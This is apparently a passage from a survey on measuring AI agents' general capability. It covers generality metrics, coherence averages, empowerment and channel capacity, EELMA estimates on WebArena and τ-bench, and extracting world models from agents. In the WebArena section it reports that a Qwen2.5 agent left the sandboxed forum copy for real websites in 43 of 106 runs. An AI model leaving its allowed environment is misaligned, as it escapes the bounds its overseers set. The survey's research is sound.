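| Script reader | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Bored expert | 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The improviser is the easiest to employ, because anyone who knows a project's difficulty knows whether the improviser will finish it. Difficulty doesn't help predict whether the script reader will. If difficulty means the number of steps, completing one long project is little evidence of generality. An agent that completes a two-hundred-step project but fails at many three-step ones has low generality under this metric, whatever its capability.

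How much an agent's scores vary from task to task can be a misleading measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first looks more general because it scores above zero on every task, with a variance of 0.016, while the second fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203. But when the researchers sort the individual questions by difficulty, they find that the second agent failed only on hard questions, whereas the first got every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

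Among 48 people and 12 programs scored with the metric on letter puzzles from the C-test, two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard puzzles that fitted their pattern but missed easy ones that didn't. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and generality (rescaled to allow for the range of difficulties) had almost no correlation (0.03).

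On another set of tasks, however, built from a simple reward-learning environment, a basic learning algorithm had about the same capability as humans and higher generality. This result is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "generality" because the metric describes only the tasks in the test. A program that solves every chess puzzle up to a certain difficulty and none above it would have infinite generality on a test made up of chess puzzles.

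The result also depends on how researchers measure difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ranked 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, a kind of decision tree came first for generality under one definition of difficulty, and a different kind of program came first under another. The metric improves on a plain average, but researchers must supply a varied set of tasks and a defensible scale of difficulty.

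### Averages that penalise a weakness

Another way to reward balance is to average the scores differently. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models on ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and used the ordinary mean to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an ordinary mean lets excellence in one ability hide total failure in another.

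His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

average(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores lower even further. An agent that scores 60, 60 and 60 gets 60 under all three. An agent that scores 100, 70 and 10 also has an ordinary mean of 60, but a geometric mean of 41 and a harmonic mean of 24. Fourati's coherence score averages the mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives the second agent about 41.5. By this method GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

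The drop for GPT-5 comes largely from a single zero, for storing long-term memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of one millionth. This floor is arbitrary, and changing it has a large effect. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but a floor ten thousand times higher, still no more than 1% of human level, would raise it to about 40%. When a model has a zero, the coherence score therefore shows that the model has a weakness but is a poor measure of its exact progress.

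Fourati also notes that the 24% is closer than the 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and results on another test could have been closer to the 58%. The scores being averaged are also hard to compare with each other. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had asked why 0.75 on one task should mean the same as 0.75 on another, and this matters for Fourati's formula because it depends on which score is lowest.

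Whether one weakness should count so heavily depends on whether the agent can work around it. Fourati argues that mental abilities rely on one another, as reasoning relies on working memory, so a severe gap limits everything else. Counting a weakness heavily makes sense when a project needs every ability at once, as the bridge needs both the permit and the loan. But people often get around severe weaknesses, as Piccard and Walsh did by diving in the Trieste. An AI that can't store memories may be able to keep notes. An agent with limited actions owes much of its capability to such workarounds, and a score based on separate abilities can miss them.

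Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and recommend that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They note that language models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles don't necessarily do better on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human preference. They blame two assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real inner property that explains success. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three games, another trains one for only handball and badminton, and the third looks for a general "athletic intelligence". Only the first robot does well at all three. The researchers stipulate this result, so the thought experiment illustrates their view but isn't evidence for it.

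Their advice is still useful, because an evaluator can record how many kinds of task a model completes without settling what intelligence is. But the evaluator still has to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is Legg and Hutter's formula with the evaluator's own weights in place of 2^(−K(μ)).

They then argue, correctly, that a mean can't distinguish an agent that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, so they also measure spread. But their formula for spread differs from the one in the 2021 paper they cite. Theirs measures how far the difficulties of an agent's successes lie from their average, regardless of whether those successes are easy or hard. By this formula, the improviser and the bored expert have the same spread, about 3.2, and count as equally general. A caller who completed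 every project from difficulty 0 to 10 would have a spread of 9.1 and count as less general than either.

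## Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent's actions can select

The measures so far all depend on which goals somebody chooses, or on how much weight each goal gets. Researchers can put off that choice by counting how many different outcomes an agent could bring about by choosing different actions. A person with a telephone can bring about many more outcomes than a person locked in a cupboard, whatever either of them wants.

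### How much an outcome reveals about an action

Suppose the caller says either "steel" or "stone" to tell a builder which material to use for the bridge. The line is bad, and the builder mishears one word in ten. An observer can find out how much control the caller has by trying to work out from the finished bridge which word the caller said.

If the caller says each word half the time, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. A steel bridge raises the probability that the caller said "steel" to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a stone bridge is just as informative. The bridge therefore reveals 0.53 bits about the word. This figure is the mutual information between the word and the bridge, meaning the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For words x and bridges y,

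I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) × p(y|x) × log₂(p(y|x) / p(y)),

where p(y|x) is the probability of bridge y after word x, and p(y) is the probability of bridge y overall. Here the sum comes to 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53.

The answer depends on how often the caller uses each word:

| How often the caller says "steel" | Bridges built of steel | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 0.53 bits |
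| Nine times in ten | 82% | 0.21 bits |
| Always | 90% | 0 bits |

A caller who always says "steel" gets the right bridge nine times in ten, but the mutual information is zero because the observer already knew the word. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information any mixture of words can achieve, which is 0.53 bits on this line. It depends only on the line and the builder. If every message gets through perfectly, the capacity is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results.

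If the builder always used the material the caller didn't ask for, the capacity would rise to a full bit, because an observer could work out the word every time. Mutual information measures how much the outcome depends on the word, not whether the caller gets the right bridge.

### Walls, open ground and boxes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to an agent's actions. An agent's empowerment over n steps is the capacity of the channel that runs from its next n actions to what its sensors report afterwards:

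empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ), over every way of choosing the n actions.

They wanted something that any animal or robot could usefully seek when it had no particular task. A bacterium can usefully seek sugar, a chimpanzee social status and a person money, and all three give their owner more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

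In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated the empowerment of an agent on an infinite grid of squares. At each step the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be on any of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which is 5 squares after one step (2.32 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits). The table compares this with other surroundings. The values in its two walled-in rows come from simple arithmetic.

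| Surroundings | Distinguishable results after five steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Walled into one square | 1 | 0 bits |
| Walled into two squares | 2 | 1 bit |
| Open grid | 61 | 5.93 bits |
| Open grid, close to a box that won't move | 58 | 5.86 bits |
| Open grid, close to a box the agent can push | About 221 | 7.79 bits |

Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of moves, or 11.6 bits, but most end on the same square as another sequence. The fixed box lowers the score slightly because it blocks some paths. The pushable box raises it because the agent can choose the box's final position as well as its own.

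The rise in empowerment disappears if the agent's sensor doesn't detect the box. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent can perceive, so a hundred actions with the same perceived result give it no empowerment. In their example, a patient makes a particular neuron fire without ever noticing. A neurosurgeon can see it happen, but the patient has no empowerment over the neuron. Similarly, a bridge fifty miles away adds nothing to the caller's empowerment unless somebody reports back. A sharper sensor also raises empowerment, even if what the agent can do to the world stays the same.

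Empowerment is a maximum over every way of acting, so it doesn't measure how well an agent chooses its actions. Two agents with the same legs and sensor on the same square have the same empowerment, even if one can find its way anywhere and the other walks in circles. In a maze of a hundred squares, Klyubin and colleagues found that the same agent's ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits in the worst position to 6.41 in the best (about 23 and 85 reachable squares). So empowerment is a good measure of an agent's circumstances but a poor measure of its general capability.

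### A random goal and a fifty-bit password

The researcher John Wentworth's version of this measure includes goals without favouring any of them. Someone assigns the agent a goal at random, and the agent acts on it. The agent's bits of optimisation are the mutual information between the goal and the outcome when the agent uses the best possible rule for turning goals into actions. If the agent observes nothing before it acts, this equals the channel capacity from actions to outcomes, because the goal can affect the outcome only through the action. The two can differ if the agent observes something first.

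Wentworth's simplest example has one bit of action, one bit of observation and one bit of outcome. An equivalent example is a staircase lamp that lights whenever its two switches are in different positions. Someone sets the downstairs switch by tossing a coin, and the agent sets the upstairs one.

| Downstairs switch | Agent chooses up | Agent chooses down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Dark | Lit |
| Down | Lit | Dark |

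An agent that can't see the downstairs switch has no control over the lamp, which lights half the time whichever position the agent chooses. If the agent can see the switch, it can copy the position to keep the lamp dark or choose the opposite position to light it. This gives it one bit of control, so observing one bit has added one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth conjectured that this was the best possible rate, so observing n bits could never add more than n bits of control. He then found a counterexample with help from other people's attempts. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but each message must include one guess at a random 50-bit password (about as hard to guess as fifteen random digits). If the guess is wrong, the channel outputs only zeros.

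A guess without the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the expected control is 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit. Knowing the password raises this to about a million bits, so fifty bits of knowledge multiply the agent's control by 2⁵⁰, roughly a million billion. No fixed multiplier works as an upper limit either, because control goes from zero bits to one in the lamp example.

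The conjecture is false as stated, but a reader who posts as dr_s replied that the example leaves out most of what the agent has to know. The agent must also know that there is a lock, where to enter the password and what the message bits control. To count this knowledge, dr_s modelled a world as a string of bits, with laws that swap some bits depending on the values of others. Describing one swap in the simplest lock requires the addresses of four bits. In a world of a trillion bits, each address takes 40 bits. By this count, an agent that needed a separate description of the rule for each bit of a million-bit message would have to know 160 million bits, far more than it controls.

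However, the laws are repetitive, so the agent can store them in a much shorter form. The rule "If these two bits match, swap this whole row with that one" takes only about 180 bits for the same message. For this reason, dr_s doubted there was a firm theorem that control can't exceed knowledge.

The laws in dr_s's model, like the laws of physics at the smallest scale, never erase information. A lock may therefore need spare bits in a known state, which it uses up by scrambling them as it works. One design used up two spare bits for a single swap and another used none, so the amount depends on the laws. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes accounting for such physical requirements by measuring empowerment per joule of energy.

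Wentworth disagreed that locks are unusual in letting a little knowledge give an agent a lot of control. Knowing which catalyst turns nitrogen into ammonia takes few bits, and it lets people make enormous quantities of fertiliser and explosives. dr_s replied that this is knowledge of laws, which scientists had to learn from a great many experiments. Both points seem right. A short fact can give an agent huge control, but only if the world already contains the lock or the chemistry and the agent already knows how to use it. An examiner who gives two candidates the same short hint may therefore help one far more than the other.

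### Why a longer chain adds no choices

Suppose the caller's word now passes through several people before it reaches the builder, and each person, including the builder, mishears one word in ten. The caller speaks once and does nothing more.

| People in the chain, including the builder | Bridges of the material ordered | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
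| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |

Adding people to the chain can lose information but can't add any, because each person knows only what the previous person passed on about the caller's wishes. Even if everyone passes the message on perfectly, a caller with two words can put the first person in only two different states, and each of those leads to one state of the second person. The caller can therefore choose between at most two outcomes, however long the chain is. This is an example of the data-processing inequality.

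Wentworth proved a version of it for optimisation. He measured the agent's control at each stage by how far the agent shifts the probabilities from a default distribution, and showed that this shift, in bits, never grows from one stage to the next. His example was an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, or 36 million bits in an hour. If a player can use an hour of input to make every character in the game fall dead at once, random input must have had at least a one in 2^36,000,000 chance of doing the same. But a reader pointed out that if the default is a player who presses nothing, any key press has probability zero, so the shift is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on what happens later.

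The size of an action's effect is separate from the number of outcomes the action can select. One word can decide whether a bridge is built from thousands of tonnes of steel or of stone, and the same word spoken to a sculptor might decide the material of a paperweight. Both are one-bit choices at most. A chain of causes can turn a small action into a large effect, but a caller who wants a bridge of a particular shape, width and colour has to specify those details.

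Incomplete knowledge of how the world works also reduces an agent's control over time. In dr_s's model, an operation the agent doesn't know about may change a bit that its plan relies on, so the number of reliable bits falls exponentially. In a world of a million bits where one operation in ten is unknown, the agent would lose half of its reliable bits after about seven million operations.

A caller who regularly gets the specified bridge at the end of a long chain must therefore have either a chain in which mistakes are very rare or a way to step in before they build up.

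### Looking and acting again

The limit applies only after the agent's last action. Suppose the caller can ring each of the ten people in turn, ask what they heard, and always hear the answer correctly. If the word is wrong, the caller repeats it once, and the person mishears the repetition one time in ten.

With checking, 99% of the bridges are built from the right material, and the mutual information rises from 0.008 to 0.91 bits. The corrections take only about one repeated message per bridge on average, because most people in the chain hear correctly the first time. The ten-person chain with checking does better than a single builder without checking.

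Klyubin and colleagues' definition leaves this out because it fixes all n actions in advance, although they noted that knowing the state of the channel can increase its capacity. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) contrasts their definition with a later one by Philippe Capdepuy (2011), in which each action can depend on earlier observations. The later definition uses directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation:

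directed information = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀…Sₜ₋₁), summing over every step t.

The bar means "given", so each term counts only what the earlier observations didn't already reveal.

Feedback still can't let an agent control more bits of the outcome than its actions contain. With ten presses of a four-key pad, an agent can never control more than 20 bits, however many policies it can choose from. Feedback helps because an agent acting blind usually controls far fewer than 20. The blind agent at the staircase lamp had one bit of action and no control over the outcome. In a long causal chain, each time the agent observes and corrects, it can recover control it would otherwise have lost.

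### Bits that reach no goal

Having many outcomes to choose from is not the same as being able to get any outcome one wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how the two are related. They use the term "goal revelation" for the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, and prove that four quantities always come in this order:

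minimum implied by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The first quantity comes from how reliably the person reaches each goal. If the person usually succeeds, an observer can usually tell what the goal was, so reliable success guarantees some goal revelation. None of the other quantities guarantees any success.

In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what the person can affect. The robot can unlock a board of seven switches and block the way to all four goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The robot can instead freeze the switches and open the way to the goals, which puts every goal within reach but allows only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would unlock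 the switches, which are useless to the person, and block the goals.

Their other example is like the perverse builder. Someone has two goals and, 90% of the time, reaches the one they pursue. Otherwise they end up in a failed state that is the same for both goals. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal they pursued. If somebody rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other's result, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

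Neither example is typical, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. Picking one of the 50 situations at random would match only 2% of the time, so this result is stronger than their comparison with a coin flip suggests. Empowerment looks like a decent guide where most of what an agent can change is worth changing. It could be a much worse guide in the real world, where a person can rearrange dust in countless ways that nobody cares about.

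### Estimating the empowerment of language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes empowerment as a proxy for an agent's general capability, meaning its average reward across many different goals. The agents are programs in which a language model reads a description of the situation, writes an action, reads the result and continues. If this proposal is right, researchers could compare agents without having to write tasks and check the answers.

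Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The later state is a random number of steps away, with smaller numbers more likely. Unlike Klyubin's measure, effective empowerment is calculated from the actions the agent actually takes, without maximizing over the ways it could choose them, so two agents in the same position can score differently.

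Mutual information is easy to estimate by counting when there are few states. With text, a counting program would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, avoids this in four stages:

1. An existing language model converts each description and action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
2. A small neural network learns to pick out the true later state from a batch that also contains later states from other runs, given only the current state.
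3. The network learns to do the same given the current state and the action.
4. The program subtracts the first kind of score from the second and averages the result.

If the true later state has a probability of 1/4 without knowledge of the action and 1/2 with it, the action supplies one bit. Each kind of score alone gives an estimate that tends to be too low, but the difference between two low estimates can be too high or too low. Some of EELMA's results are negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

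Song and colleagues checked EELMA on puzzles small enough to estimate empowerment by counting as well. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid where boxes walled it in, left it a way out, or walled it in but could be pushed. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods in the Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counts was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means both methods put the states in the same order. As in Klyubin's grid, the agent scored lowest when fixed boxes walled it in and highest when the boxes could be pushed. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, the typical error for counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. EELMA therefore estimates effective empowerment reasonably well, at least in small puzzles.

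They then compared many models on the same two games, including several GPT models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and various sizes of the openly available Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Models with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning before each move reduced its effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 bits to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

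### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests were WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on copies of websites, and τ-bench, in which they handle customer-service requests with software tools. The WebArena agents used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on three of the four websites, with only four models on each. They found no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop, and suggest that the models could navigate it well enough but struggled to reason about prices.

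Their reward shrinks with every step an agent takes, so it favours quick successes. The picture changes with plain success rates, shown here with the effective empowerment for the three models whose figures they list in full:

| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit (forum) | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
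| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every website, but o3 completed more tasks on three of the four. Overall, o3 had 99 successes and GPT-4o had 92, a gap too small to show that o3 was better. Still, GPT-4o's clear lead in empowerment didn't come with a lead in tasks completed. On the forum, o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower empowerment.

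Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the forum but had about as much empowerment there as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the copy of the forum for real websites, where it could reach many new pages but could not complete the task.

Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench. On airline requests, where the models passed 28% to 34% of the tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did reward. On retail requests, where they passed only 3% to 7%, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, so their actions strongly affected the responses they received, but almost none of that effect helped a customer.

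When the researchers pooled the websites, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39 across 16 combinations of model and website. In τ-bench it was 0.71 across six combinations. Simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions are, predicted reward less well in both cases. But with so few combinations, neither correlation would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence that empowerment tracks performance in realistic settings is weak.

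EELMA was better at identifying important moments. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer the shop. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The login resembles Wentworth's password example, since typing a few characters gave the agent access to a large part of the website. A monitor that flags such moments could be useful even if the average score is a poor measure of general capability.

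### Does the score measure general capability?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options don't always mean more capability, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. They also acknowledge that the measure misses influence over other people's beliefs and decisions, and that it is uninformative when reasoning is the obstacle, when agents control irrelevant things, or when every model fails nearly all the time.

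A more basic difficulty is that, by definition, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, however good its actions are. Anyone who knows the state already knows the action, so learning the action gives them no further information. An agent can score very well by acting at random, because its actions can't be predicted from the state.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four one-way doors, each leading to a different room. An examiner names a room, and the measure compares the door the agent chooses with the room it ends up in.

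| What the agent does | Rooms the examiner names | Success | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the right door | All four equally often | 100% | 2 bits |
| Takes the right door | Always the first | 100% | 0 bits |
| Picks a door at random | All four equally often | 25% | 2 bits |
| Always takes the door after the right one | All four equally often | 0% | 2 bits |

The first two rows describe the same agent. Its score falls from 2 bits to 0 because the examiner stopped varying the goals, just as the caller who always says "steel" conveys no information. The other two agents also score 2 bits, although they succeed far less often.

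Song and colleagues adapt a mathematical argument from earlier work by Vivek Myers and others to link effective empowerment to reward. It assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that the agent is more likely to take actions that bring more reward. The last assumption rules out the random agent and the one that always takes the wrong door. The argument therefore applies to agents that already pursue their goals sensibly, but whether an agent does so is a large part of what a capability test is supposed to find out.

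EELMA never receives the agents' goals and doesn't need anyone to check whether the agents reached them, but someone still has to choose the goals. The researchers gave the agents goals to make them act, and had a language model write extra ones for WebArena. A different set of goals could change the scores without any change in the agents.

Giving every agent the same varied goals would make the scores easier to compare, and adding a random agent would show how much of a score comes from variety alone. But the examiner could distinguish the first agent in the hall from the last only by checking whether each agent reached the room it was sent to, which means measuring the ordinary success rate that EELMA was meant to replace.

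## Goal depth: what success at multi-step goals proves about an agent

A success rate measures how often an agent reaches its goals, but not whether the agent knows how its surroundings work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't do well at certain multi-step goals without that knowledge. By watching which action the agent chooses first for each goal, an examiner can extract this knowledge as a world model, a representation that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action.

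An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), is summarized by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem counts any fixed rule for choosing actions as a model, even one that picks the same action in every state, such as leaving a heater on all the time.

### Goals made of ordered sub-goals

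Richens and colleagues keep one environment and vary the goals, whereas Legg and Hutter average success over many environments. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called the transition probability. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake permanently puts a state out of reach.

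A sub-goal is a condition on the state, the action or both, and it must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine or tell an engineer about it. The repair takes N actions in a set order, and each must produce the right result before the next, so the repair option has depth N. Finding and alerting the engineer is a single sub-goal, however many corridors the robot must search. The whole goal therefore has depth N.

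The failure rate δ (delta) is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent, as a fraction of the best agent's success rate. Suppose the robot has time to attempt the repair, which would work 40% of the time, or to look for the engineer, which would work 80% of the time, but not both. The best possible agent looks for the engineer, so a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. A robot that always attempts the repair has a δ of at least 0.5.

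This example adds a deadline, whereas "eventually" has no time limit in the paper. Without a deadline, a robot that can get from any state to any other is certain to find the engineer if it keeps looking. Richens and colleagues seem to overlook this when they suggest that repairing the machine may be the better choice if the engineer is hard to find.

### How accurate the model must be

The main theorem concerns an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and the error is limited by

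|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 11, the limit is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. The table gives it for deeper goals and for a much less reliable agent.

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The 0.71 bound doesn't constrain the error, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have accurate knowledge if it does so on deep enough goals.

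The limit is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 the error can be nearly five times P itself. An agent can therefore do well by this standard without knowing that a rare accident is possible.

The limit is zero for events that are certain or impossible. In a deterministic environment, goals of depth 3 are enough to determine the whole model, and deeper goals add no evidence about what the agent knows.

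### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the machine stalls from time to time, and pressing its restart button gets it running again 30% of the time. An examiner who wants to recover this figure from the robot's behaviour can offer it a choice between two tasks:

- Flash your lamp now, then press the button on the stalled machine ten times, with at most k restarts.
- Sound your horn now, then press the button on the stalled machine ten times, with more than k restarts.

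The lamp and the horn don't affect the machine. Choosing one commits the robot to one of the tasks, because it can't change its first action later. The best possible robot starts with the action for the more likely task.

| k | At most k restarts | More than k restarts | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Horn |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Horn |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Horn |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Lamp |
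| 4 | 85% | 15% | Lamp |

The robot switches from horn to lamp at k = 3, so the estimate is three restarts out of ten, or 0.3. A robot with a δ of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because flashing its lamp at k = 2 would give it a 38% chance of success, well below nine-tenths of 62%. A robot with a δ of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

Each press adds two sub-goals: pressing the button on a stalled machine and getting the specified result. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with N presses has a depth of 2N + 1, or 21 for ten presses. The examiner repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, and never needs to see the robot finish a task.

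### Agents that want only immediate results

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals about the next state without containing any such model. Suppose the robot wants the machine running at the next step, and can either press the button or kick the machine. It only needs to know which is more likely to work. It will press the button whether the chances of success are 30% for the button and 10% for the kick, or 90% and 80%.

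These choices show how the actions rank, but not how likely each one is to work. The proof uses the case where every action works equally well. Any choice is then perfect, whether the shared probability is 1% or 99%, so no procedure can recover that probability from the choices. The ten-press goals reveal more because they make the robot compare a probability with a number that the examiner controls.

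### The experiment

To test the method, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of training, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random action. The test goals were simpler than the ten-press ones. An agent could meet each goal with either a run of successes or a run of failures, such as five restarts in a row or eight failures in a row.

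The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of the amounts of training.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

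This trend comes from comparing well-trained agents with poorly trained ones. For agents with the same training, goals deeper than about 100 barely improved the estimates. Ten thousand random steps give an agent about 100 tries at each combination of state and action. An estimate of a one-in-five probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, so the method had probably recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

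When goals are this deep, a small error can cause near-total failure. Suppose an agent mistakes a 49% chance of success for 51%. Given a choice between aiming for a hundred successes in a row and a hundred failures in a row, it picks the successes. Its chance of achieving them is only 2% of the best possible chance, which it would have had by picking the failures. Even that best chance is about 6 in 10³⁰, so nobody could measure this failure rate by watching the agent try, and it has to be calculated from the true probabilities.

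*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) helps explain the experiment's success with a theorem that requires only a low average failure rate on the test goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does badly throughout, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. An examiner therefore needs independent evidence that an agent succeeds before treating the recovered model as a description of the real environment.

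The experiment also has a limitation that the paper's main text doesn't make clear. According to the appendix, the researchers gave every agent an explicit world model, learned from its training steps, which the agent used to choose its actions. The recovery method had access only to those choices, so the experiment shows that the method can find a model known to be there, but doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

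### Depth without indirect means

The goals in the proof get all their depth from repeating one transition, so a long chain of sub-goals is not necessarily evidence of resourcefulness. Pressing a restart button a hundred times gives a goal of depth 201, but nothing the robot achieves on one press helps it with the next. When the caller with the telephone gets a bridge built, each step does help with the next, since the caller needs the plans to get the permit and the permit to get the loan.

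Depth counts only the sub-goals that the examiner lists. "Get the plans, then the permit, then the loan, then the bridge" has depth 4, while "Get a bridge built eventually" has depth 1, even though the agent still has to discover that it needs the plans, the permit and the loan. An examiner can list fewer sub-goals for an agent that is better at inventing indirect means, so depth measures the complexity of the instructions better than it measures the agent's ingenuity.

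Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that after the first action, an agent that moves at random does as well as any other on the goals in the proof. It will eventually return to a stalled machine and press the button, and it can't influence whether the machine restarts. The agent shows understanding only in its first choice, when it judges which task is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking a long time.

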